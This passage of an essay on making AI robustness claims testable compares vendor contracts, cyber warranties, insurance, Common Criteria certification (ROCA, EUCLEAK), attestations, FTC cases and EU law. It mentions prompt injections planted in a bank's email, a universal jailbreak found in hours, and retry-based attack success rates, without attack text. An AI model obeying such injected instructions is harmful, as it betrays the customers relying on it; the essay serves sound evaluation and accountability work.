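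### Contracts that restrict testing

Some terms make it risky for customers to test a robustness claim. OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A bank that plants a harmless injection in its own mailbox to see whether the agent obeys is arguably trying to bypass those measures. OpenAI may never object, but a customer that breaks this rule loses its protection against claims for indirect damages, so its lawyers may advise against testing.

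Google Cloud's terms are better because they expressly allow customers to run benchmarks. But they forbid customers to let a third party run them, and most companies would need to hire specialists for a serious attack. A customer may publish its results only if it includes everything needed to replicate the test and lets Google benchmark the customer's own products in return.

The replication rule in Google's terms is reasonable for a test of database speed, but it would require a customer who publishes a robustness result to publish working attacks too. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own attacks private when they publish success rates, and Google's terms would not let its customers do the same. A simple exception would solve this by letting customers publish the rate and give the attacks only to Google.

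### Uptime and security guarantees

Vendors do make measurable promises about availability. In an older service-level agreement for Dataflow, a data-processing product, Google Cloud promised monthly uptime of at least 99.5%, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If Google missed the target, customers' only remedy was credits towards their bills. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's main agreement contains an uptime figure, though an individual order form could add one.

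The Dataflow promise is modest but falsifiable, because it names the service, the measure, the threshold, the period and the remedy. Availability also depends partly on attackers, who can take a service offline by flooding it with requests. Cloud companies can promise uptime anyway, since credits limit what they pay and their agreements usually exclude causes beyond their reasonable control. A robustness promise with such a broad exclusion would be useless, because every attack is carried out by someone else and so could be excluded.

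Security companies have gone further and offered cash. In 2016 SentinelOne introduced a guarantee against ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. It offered $1,000 for each affected computer, up to $1 million per customer. In 2018 CrowdStrike offered customers whose protection was managed by its own staff up to $1 million towards the costs of a breach.

SentinelOne's payout would reach its cap at 1,000 computers, so a company with 10,000 encrypted machines would receive $100 for each, far less than the disruption would cost. CrowdStrike guaranteed the result only for a managed service, where its own people controlled the settings. AI vendors similarly have more control over a finished agent than over a model that customers build into their own products.

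In 2020, Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore published an article titled *Cyber Warranties: Market Fix or Marketing Trick?* The hopeful view of these warranties, which comes from the economics of signalling, is that they help buyers tell good security products from bad ones, which is otherwise hard to do. A company with a bad product would have to pay out more often, so only a company with a good one can afford a generous guarantee. The sceptical view is that a company can advertise a large sum but set conditions under which it will hardly ever pay.

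The headline amount doesn't show which view is right. A guarantee may never have paid out because the product is excellent, or because customers always fail some condition, such as installing every update or reporting the attack in time. A vendor could help buyers tell which by publishing how many claims it received, how many it paid and why it rejected the rest.

### Insurance and the price of a bounded promise

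Insurers have begun to insure against AI failures, but their policies can cover quite different events. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In the basic arrangement, a vendor guarantees its customer a measurable level of performance, such as a maximum error rate. If the system measurably falls short, the vendor compensates the customer and Munich Re reimburses the vendor.

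The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it launched in 2025. Certified agents undergo new technical tests at least every quarter, which is better than a single test at launch. The insurance pays only for losses the policy covers, so a bad test result alone wouldn't compensate anyone. The certificate's value to a buyer depends on what the testers tried and which losses the policy excludes, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist every attack.

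Vendors have a serious argument against promising robustness. Insurers price fire cover from long records of fires, but past attack rates are a less reliable guide because attackers study models, and one new technique can make last year's success rate irrelevant. Unlike fires in different cities, the losses may also occur together, because a jailbreak or injection that works on one customer's agent may work on every agent that uses the same model.

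This is a good argument against a promise to pay for all the harm that any attack might cause, but a much weaker one against a promise to pay a fixed amount if a specified test goes badly. Vendors already pay limited amounts for successful attacks through bug bounties. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for breaking its prototype classifiers, and it didn't need to predict every possible attack to choose that figure.

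Suppose a vendor claims that a named attacker succeeds in under 1% of scenarios. An independent tester tries 300 fresh scenarios each quarter, and the vendor credits each of 200 customers $50,000 if the attacker succeeds in seven or more. The vendor would owe at most $10 million per test, and its expected cost would depend on the attacker's true success rate.

| True share of scenarios that fall | Chance that seven or more of 300 fall | Expected cost per test |
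|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | $9,000 |
| 1% | 3% | $330,000 |
| 2% | 39% | $3.9 million |
| 3% | 80% | $8.0 million |

A vendor with a true rate of 3% would expect to pay several hundred times as much as one with a rate of 0.5%. The promise would therefore be a strong signal of robustness, because a vendor with a weak model could hardly afford to make it. It would also be hard to fake with fine print, provided that the tester chose the scenarios and the vendor had no say in the scoring.

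The table also shows why an insurer would be nervous. If a new technique raised the true rate from 1% to 2%, the expected cost would increase twelvefold, making the old premium far too low. All 200 customers would claim at once, so the insurer couldn't offset losses on some with gains on others. It could limit the damage by setting a new price after each quarterly test. It would also need to keep up to $10 million available, which makes the promise expensive but still possible to price.

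If the vendor pays on a test result instead of for each successful attack, customers can't collect by attacking their own agents. But a bank whose agent leaks its records in a quarter when the model passes the test would receive nothing, and if the model failed, even a bank that suffered no attack would receive $50,000. The credit mainly penalizes a false claim and compensates customers only incidentally, so the bank would still need its own insurance against leaks.

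## Common Criteria: certification against a stated strength of attacker

A promise that a certain kind of attacker will fail needs an agreed measure of that attacker's strength. Makers of smart cards and other security products have had such a measure for decades in Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, whose latest edition is ISO/IEC (2026) 15408. Each certificate specifies the strength of attacker that the product resisted. Safes are rated similarly, for example for 30 minutes of resistance to a stated set of tools.

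### From security target to certificate

The vendor first writes a security target, which identifies the product, the threats it should withstand and the conditions of use. Many security targets follow a protection profile, a template for one type of product. A licensed laboratory then examines and attacks the product, and a certification body, often a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The vendor usually starts the process but, unlike a supplier who signs its own attestation, doesn't decide whether it has passed.

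In August 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a security chip made by Infineon (BSI, 2025). The certificate covers one hardware version, four firmware versions and a list of optional software libraries, each with its version numbers. Customers can check that they have the right library by computing the file's hash. BSI also names three components that the evaluation did not cover.

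BSI reports that no attack scenario with "high" attack potential succeeded, provided that customers apply the measures Infineon requires. This is another report that a search found nothing, but it is more useful than most because "high" has a published definition. An outsider who breaks the chip with less effort than that would refute the claim that it resists such attacks.

The certificate is valid for five years, but BSI warns that attack methods evolve and recommends a fresh assessment every year or so for customers who need current results. Infineon must tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability that Infineon or anyone else finds. BSI may revoke the certificate and gives no warranty on the chip.

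If Infineon changes the product, the certificate doesn't automatically cover the new version. The company can apply for maintenance, a lighter procedure for minor changes, or for a new certification, in which the laboratory may reuse earlier results. The August 2025 certificate is the eighth for this chip family since 2019, or about one every ten months.

### How evaluators score an attacker

Certificates usually carry an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which mostly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product's design and development. Resistance to attack has a separate scale, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the first level, the evaluators search public sources for weaknesses and test whether they can be exploited. At the second, they add their own analysis, and from the third upwards they also study source code and assume stronger attackers. The Infineon chip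 has EAL5 overall but AVA_VAN.5, the highest level on that scale, so a buyer who looked only at the EAL number would miss how strong an attacker the evaluators assumed.

Common Criteria calls the attacker's strength "attack potential". Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs, and the product passes if every working attack scores enough points. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CCMB, 2022), the evaluators' handbook, lists the thresholds.

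| Level | Attack potential the product must resist | Minimum cost of any working attack |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 points |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | 14 points |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 points |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 points |

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes an attack on Infineon chips that could let someone with a few minutes' physical access to a security key copy the secret inside it. The equipment cost about €10,000, although Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope for part of the work. The project took two years, with long pauses.

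The first column of scores below is for finding the weakness and using it. The second is for someone who starts from Roche's paper and needs, at a guess, up to a month to rebuild the software.

| Factor | Range of points | First attack | Repeat from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 6 |
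| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke tools) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 30 | 15 |

At 30 points, the first attack is beyond what even AVA_VAN.5 requires a product to resist. At 15 points, the same chip would qualify only for AVA_VAN.3, because publication removed most of the work of the attack. A robustness claim therefore needs to specify a date as well as an attacker.

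The first score also depends on how evaluators count Roche's pauses. If the actual work took four months, time would score 13 points instead of 19, and the total would be 24, one point short of the AVA_VAN.5 threshold. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the chip had failed, but they could trace the disagreement to how they counted the time.

These scores only illustrate the method. Smart-card evaluators use a different table, which scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adapts the factors to another kind of hardware. A new edition of the general methodology, ISO/IEC 18045, came out in May 2026.

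### ROCA

In October 2017, researchers announced a flaw in how an Infineon library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's library chose primes with a hidden pattern, which made them much easier to recover. According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+.

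*ROCA* (2017), a commentary from the security company RSA, stressed that an attacker needed only the public key and computing time. Bernstein and Lange's *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017) gives the discoverers' estimate that breaking a key of a common length would take at most 140.8 years on one processor core. That is about seven weeks on 1,000 cores. The certified chips had protections against attackers with probes and microscopes, but this attack required no physical access to a chip.

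Estonia used the chips in its national identity cards. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that the country blocked the affected cards on November 3, 2017 and began issuing new digital certificates for them. These certificates are for cardholders' keys and are distinct from a Common Criteria certificate, which is for the chip.

At least one affected product remains on the European Commission's October 2025 list of approved signature devices because EU law preserves older approvals until May 2027. The Commission warns in the list that an attacker could feasibly derive the private key from the public key at all but two of the device's key lengths (European Commission, 2025). A later report restricts how users may generate keys. A buyer who checked only whether the device was listed would miss both the warning and the restriction.

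### EUCLEAK

Roche exploited a weakness in another part of Infineon's library. The chip uses a fresh secret number to sign each message, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the long-term key. The duration of one step in signing varied slightly with the number, and Roche could measure the differences from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

Roche demonstrated the full attack on a Feitian smart card and a YubiKey, a popular login device, and found strong signs of the same weakness in two other Infineon products. Roche estimated that the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips were affected, but it developed a patch.

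If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the weakness, the chance that all of them would miss it would be under 2%. Either the chance was much lower than 5% or the evaluations weren't independent, and both are plausible. Laboratories reuse earlier results, evaluate the same library in many chips and work from the same guidance on attack methods. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, so evaluators may have assumed that it was safe. Eighty certificates on one library, a bit like ten runs of one prompt-injection scenario, look like more evidence than they are.

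### What happened to the certificates

Roche informed Infineon, BSI and the French cybersecurity agency on April 19, 2024. Infineon reported a working patch on July 26, and Roche published on September 3. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI later issued three new certificates for patched versions of Infineon's TPMs, chips that protect keys in computers. The earliest date for one of them in BSI's *Zertifizierte Produkte* is October 9, about eleven weeks after Infineon reported the patch.

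On November 7, 2024, two months after the attack became public, BSI issued a new certificate for Infineon's M7892 chip, listing changes to the guidance and an added library. The certificate's title (BSI, 2024) still includes version 1.02.013 of the elliptic-curve library, the version Roche gives for the Feitian card. The new guidance may tell developers how to avoid the weakness, and the certificate holds only if they follow it. But a buyer who saw the date could easily assume that the certificate covered only repaired software.

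The sharpest dispute was over electronic identity cards for German doctors. In January 2025, Gematik, which oversees the country's digital health network, withdrew its approval for use of the affected cards in the network. This approval was separate from the Common Criteria certificate. One card provider switched to another manufacturer. Another, SHC+Care, sued and won, and a higher court upheld the ruling. According to heise online's *Digital Health*, the court saw no acute danger because an attacker would need the card, its PIN, special equipment and expert knowledge. Doctors could use affected cards for qualified signatures until June 30, 2026, almost 22 months after Roche's paper.

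I think both sides were partly right. The card's protection was weaker than its buyers had reason to expect, but few doctors were likely to meet someone who could exploit the weakness. Anthropic and US officials had a similar disagreement over Fable 5. A claim can be false without the failure being an emergency, which is a reason to decide in advance what should follow from a false claim and what should follow from an emergency.

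BSI may revoke a Common Criteria certificate when an exploitable vulnerability becomes known, but it doesn't have to. Some authorities keep a public record of certificates that are no longer valid. A-SIT's *Historical QSCD Certificates*, an Austrian register of signature devices, lists expired and revoked certificates with the reason and, in some cases, the replacement. Buyers have no comparable register of which claims in old AI system cards still hold.

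### Cost, delay and narrow scope

Critics usually complain that Common Criteria is slow and expensive. Roche calls the evaluations "tedious and extremely time consuming", especially at AVA_VAN.5, and says the delays leave manufacturers selling hardware that can look outdated. *Common Criteria in 2026*, an article by the testing company QIMA, describes evaluations from EAL5 upwards as long and expensive. The rules are also long. The 2022 methodology has 471 pages, and CCMB's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) adds 263 pages of corrections and interpretations to the criteria and methodology.

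One response is to fix the evaluators' time in advance. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022) describes a European standard that does this, estimating the work for each task and defining skill levels for evaluators. A fixed time limit makes the price predictable and lets the buyer know how much effort went into the evaluation. However, the evaluators may run out of time before they find a difficult flaw, though the longer evaluations also missed EUCLEAK.

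The other common complaint is that a certificate can cover very little of what people buy. *IT Evaluation & Assessment*, from the laboratory atsec, lists a July 2026 evaluation of FileVault, the disk encryption in Apple's macOS 26. A careless reader might think that it covers the whole operating system. BSI's 2025 report on the Infineon chip likewise omits, as German law provides, a rating of algorithms suitable for encryption and decryption, which is close to where the ROCA flaw lay.

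A narrow claim is at least a clear one, and "most robust model yet" would be better if it were narrower too. But buyers benefit from that clarity only if they read the scope, and a logo on a product page doesn't encourage them to. BSI requires Infineon to refer to the full report whenever it advertises the certificate, which seems a sensible rule for AI vendors' headlines as well.

Roche's behaviour is perhaps the best defence of the scheme. Infineon offered a patched chip for testing, but Roche declined because the fix would be hard to verify without the source code, and left the job to the licensed laboratory, which had the code. Roche also advised people to keep using the vulnerable devices rather than switch to products without a secure chip.

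### What carries over to AI models

An AI vendor could adopt the basic form of a Common Criteria claim now. The claim would name a model version, its safeguards and settings, the attacker's skill, time and access, and the outside laboratory that did the testing. Keeping attack methods secret needn't prevent this. Smart-card laboratories work from a confidential guide to them, while the thresholds and the verdict are public.

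The existing points would be of little use for AI models, though. The UK AI Security Institute took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and the general table gives no points for time to an attack that takes less than a day. Even with 8 points for several kinds of expert and 1 for access, the total would be 9, below the 10 needed for the lowest level, unless the testers relied on inside knowledge. The table also gives the same score to a jailbreak found in five minutes and one found in ten hours, although that difference is most of the progress AI safeguards have made. AI models would need their own table, as smart cards do, with finer divisions of time and points for the number of attempts and the attacking model.

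Probability is harder to fit into this scheme. A Common Criteria evaluator can treat one working attack within the stated strength as a failure, but an attack on a language model may work only once in 200 tries. If the attacker can retry freely, the scheme can count the low success rate as extra attack time. At one minute per try and a 0.5% success rate, the attack takes 200 minutes on average, which is still quick. For an attacker who gets one chance to plant an instruction in a bank's email, the 0.5% success rate matters much more than the average time. An AI robustness claim therefore needs a success rate and an attack budget as well as a grade for the attacker.

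Frequent model updates also make certification difficult. Eleven weeks for a new certificate is quick for smart cards, but Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. A lighter maintenance procedure for small changes may not be enough, because Fable 5.1 was a small change and was still much weaker against persuasion than Fable 5. Engineers can often tell which functions a change to conventional software affects, but nobody can yet do that reliably for a retrained model.

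The lack of a fixed list of attacks does not rule out certification. ISO/IEC (2022), a technical report on the 2022 standards, distinguishes specification-based evaluation, which checks a product against set requirements and tests, from attack-based evaluation, which looks for ways to break it. AI testers make a similar distinction between static test sets and adaptive attackers. An AI certificate would have to be attack-based to mean much, and it would carry the same risk as Infineon's certificate, that the next attack is one nobody has thought of.

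Work on applying Common Criteria to AI is at an early stage. The programme of ICCC, the international Common Criteria conference, includes a proposal for a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems, which its presenters connect to the technical standards needed for the EU's AI Act. They contrast their approach with the usual focus on attacking the model itself. Their approach would suit agents, whose safety depends heavily on the filters and permissions around the model, but a profile is only a template, and laboratories would still have to evaluate products against it.

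The 2026 ICCC agenda includes talks on applying Common Criteria to a database sold as an online service and on adapting it to the rapid development of 5G equipment. A hosted AI model raises both difficulties. Outside Common Criteria, SecureIQLab (2026) published a test plan in March for products that control what AI models and agents may read, say and do. Publishing a plan before the results makes it harder to choose the tests afterwards, but a buyer would still need to know how strong an attacker the plan assumes.

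## Software security attestations and the penalties for false ones

A Common Criteria laboratory attacks a product before anyone certifies it. Most software buyers settle for a cheaper assurance, a signed statement about the vendor's practices from the vendor or an auditor it hired. These attestations rarely cover resistance to attack, but governments can punish false ones, sometimes without showing that anyone was hacked.

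### The US attestation form

In 2019, attackers broke into the systems SolarWinds used to build its network software, and in early 2020 they hid malicious code in a customer update. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* recounts that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then directed the cybersecurity agency CISA to write a standard form for companies selling software to the government. OMB gave this instruction in memorandum M-22-18 of September 2022, and CISA released the form on March 11, 2024, according to its page *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*.

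In the draft form reproduced in Chainguard's *CISA Secure Software Development Attestation Form (Draft)*, the signatory affirms that the company "presently makes consistent use of the following practices". The company must build its software in protected environments, which includes keeping them separate and monitoring who has access. It must also try in good faith to keep its source code trustworthy, record where its components came from, check for vulnerabilities before release and accept reports of new ones.

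According to *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors*, a law firm's summary of the final version of the form, the chief executive may sign it or delegate signing to an employee with authority to bind the company. A company that submits a third-party assessment instead doesn't have to sign.

All of this concerns how the company makes software. An AI vendor could therefore sign truthfully even if its agent obeyed every malicious email it read. Even the promise to accept vulnerability reports may not help much, since many AI vendors don't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

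The statements on the form are falsifiable, but mostly by insiders. An engineer at the company may know that it never checks its code before release, while a customer can attack the finished product for months without learning this.

### What OMB changed in 2026

On January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum, M-23-16. OMB's new memorandum, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argues that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) notes a second complaint, that the old policy ignored insecure hardware.

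Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security requirements. They may continue to use the form, but a vendor has to sign it only if an agency asks. They may also require vendors to supply, on request, a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The change wasn't a complete surprise, because the Trump administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, as Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes.

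### SOC 2 reports

Private buyers more often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the company decides whether to include the others. The company also writes the description of its own system and chooses the controls to meet the criteria.

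In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

Suppose a company requires that departing employees lose their access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the company has a procedure that should achieve this. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also pick 25 people who left during the year and check when each of them lost access. If the company had broken its rule 5% of the time, there would still be a 28% chance that the auditor found no violations among the 25. A clean sample of 25 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, by the same calculation that gave 0.42% for 720 failed attacks.

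The auditor gives "reasonable assurance" that the description is fair and the controls were suitable and, in a Type 2 report, that the controls operated effectively. The auditor doesn't guarantee that nobody can break in, or that the controls kept working after the period the report covers. The company may also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the report, so a buyer has to check whether the report covers the cloud provider that runs the model.

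An AI vendor could list "we red-team every model before release" as a control. The auditor would then check for evidence that the red-teaming happened, but wouldn't normally repeat it or object to a high attack success rate. The report could therefore be clean even if the red-teamers had broken the model every time. It would still be useful to a bank concerned about a different risk, such as the vendor's employees reading its data.

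### Illumina and the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives insiders a reason to report false claims.

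Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, filed such a suit in September 2023. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million, and Lenore received $1.9 million of that, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

The government alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, and that its program for finding and fixing them was inadequate. It also alleged that Illumina falsely represented that the software adhered to security standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. In the *Settlement Agreement*, the government contends that the claims for payment were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred".

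The alleged representation could be tested because investigators can compare a written standard with a company's design records and staffing, without having to find a successful hack. If a vendor says only that it takes security seriously, investigators have no standard to compare with its records.

But the case is a weak precedent. Illumina denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that the company said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement with Medical Device Company for Cybersecurity Violations* (2025) calls the legal theory untested for life-science companies. The settlement agreement also doesn't identify which NIST or international standards Illumina claimed to meet, so a reader can't repeat the comparison.

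A smaller case involved a more precise statement. White & Case's *DOJ Secures First-of-Its-Kind Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement* describes how the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million over allegations that included submitting false security scores. MORSECORP had given itself 104 on a Defense Department scale that ran from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142. Because the claim was a score on a defined scale, a second assessor could check it, which left little to dispute.

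An AI vendor selling to the government takes a similar risk if it invents or doctors an attack success rate. A bank that relied on the same false figure couldn't sue under the False Claims Act, which protects federal money, and would have to turn to its contract or a fraud claim.

### Workado's 98.3%

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on behalf of private buyers because the law it enforces bans deceptive business practices generally. One FTC case concerned Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate.

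According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado hadn't built the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted it for marketing copy, other everyday writing, and text from other AI models, but never tested it on them.

Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results on academic text. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. So the FTC could refute the advertisement with the same published tests Workado had relied on. An AI vendor would make a similar mistake if it measured an attack success rate on coding tasks and advertised it for browsing.

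Workado's claim was badly wrong, but the FTC also mixed up two metrics when it announced the proposed settlement. It gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text and said that it "did no better than a coin toss", but 53.2% was the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If that figure and the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would be right about half of them.

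The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of August 21, 2025, required no payment and no admission of wrongdoing. For 20 years, Workado may not make a claim about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep its test data and protocols, a record of how it kept training data out of the tests, its reasons for thinking the test data suits the expected use, and any evidence that contradicts the claim. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. Each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

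Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined because it considered the duty to have evidence sufficient. Workado can therefore choose its own tester, though the FTC can ask to see the records.

### "Cannot be fooled by a photo or video image"

An earlier FTC case involved a claim closer to one about robustness, because it concerned resistance to an attacker. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for uses such as giving people access to a home security system. It advertised that its anti-spoofing technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". Someone who holds up a photo of the owner is an attacker in the same sense as someone who plants an instruction in an email.

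The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision alleges that the company's testing was insufficient to support its unqualified claim that the system "cannot be fooled", not that anyone had fooled it. This standard differs from falsifiability and is in some ways better for buyers. A sceptic has to produce a successful attack to refute the claim, whereas the FTC can ask the vendor for its evidence and treat a lack of it as a violation. A sensible vendor would therefore limit the claim to the attacks it had tried.

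The complaint also challenges IntelliVision's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The company had submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing, and by one measure of error they weren't among NIST's top 100 in December 2023. An AI vendor's claim of "our most robust model yet" would be just as easy to check if a public body compared the models.

The FTC has finalised its order against IntelliVision. The proposed version, *Decision and Order*, requires the company to support any claim about detecting spoofing with competent testing, and to document the method, the dates and any result that calls the claim into question.

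Advertising law therefore discourages sweeping claims, while contract law mostly discourages precise ones, because vague claims can be dismissed as puffery. A vendor can avoid liability under both with a phrase as vague as "built with security in mind", so the FTC's cases help buyers only if the vendor has said something definite.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Europe has written more of this into general rules, although several haven't taken effect yet. The dates below reflect the EU's July 2026 changes to its AI Act.

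| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, enforceable from August 2, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 11, 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main requirements | December 11, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys | August 2, 2028 |

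The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. The manufacturer assesses the security risks, documents how the product meets the law's requirements, and signs a declaration of conformity. Most products do not need an independent assessment, but some riskier categories, such as firewalls, do.

The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period and tell buyers when that period ends. The period lasts at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Five years is a long time for an AI vendor that replaces its models every few months, but the vendor might meet the duty by updating the product that contains the model.

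Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also apply to older products. An attack that a researcher demonstrates on their own account doesn't trigger them, because a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is evidence that a malicious actor used it without the owner's permission.

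The Act's coverage of AI models is less clear. A model that customers reach only through an online interface is probably a service outside its scope. But the Act also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work. Claude Code is an installed program that can't do much without the model on Anthropic's servers, so the model may well fall under the Act as part of that product.

If so, the Act's ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities could be awkward to apply. The ban is subject to the manufacturer's risk assessment. Anthropic has published tests in which injections sometimes succeed, so it knows of a weakness. A strict reading of the ban might keep every current AI agent off the market, while a loose one would let a vendor excuse almost any attack success rate as an acceptable risk. A vendor can't avoid the ban by staying ignorant of weaknesses, because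 the Act also requires regular security testing.

Breaches of the main requirements can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities misleading information is €5 million or 1%.

### Stating tested robustness under the AI Act

The AI Act goes further and requires a statement about robustness for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider's instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it has "tested and validated", the level users can expect, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Stating an expected level is a prediction, which goes beyond reporting that past testers found nothing.

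The word "robustness" may mislead buyers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes resistance to attackers from non-adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system copes with ordinary changes in its data. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults under robustness, and resistance to attackers under cybersecurity. A provider could therefore truthfully report high robustness for a system that had never faced an attacker, so a buyer concerned about attacks should look for the cybersecurity level instead.

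Article 15 also requires the provider to declare its accuracy metrics, but that requirement doesn't cover resistance to attacks. A provider might try to satisfy Article 13 by describing that resistance as "high", when a buyer needs an attack success rate and a number of attempts. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could fix this. Recital 74, an explanatory passage, adds that the information should be free of misleading statements.

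High-risk systems include those used to assess whether a person is creditworthy or should get a job. A bank's credit-scoring tool would therefore need such a statement, but its email assistant probably wouldn't, even though strangers can send the assistant instructions.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems already on sale before the new dates are mostly exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, so vendors have some reason to launch early. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

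The amending law also gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and appoint independent experts. It must publish its decisions on violations, including the companies' names and any penalties, so buyers will learn more from these decisions than from a private arbitration.

### Adversarial testing in the Code of Practice

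Large general-purpose models have separate rules. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models that could pose systemic risks to carry out and document adversarial testing. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to a small number of the most advanced providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects those providers to test their models.

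Signatories agree to test whether techniques such as jailbreaking can defeat their safety measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that they must also use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities, and match those methods to the people likely to misuse it. A signatory that expects skilled attackers therefore can't test only with amateurs. Common Criteria grades attackers in a similar way, but here the signatory decides who the likely attackers are, and there is no points table to check that choice against.

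The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The test for similarity includes comparable performance on benchmarks, which would be a poor guide to robustness because two models can do equally well on ordinary tasks and differ greatly under attack. Even a minor update can make a model much weaker against persuasion, as happened with Fable 5.1.

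The Code mainly covers large-scale harms, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. A vendor could follow it closely and still publish nothing about whether an email can hijack a customer's agent. Much of what signatories write goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

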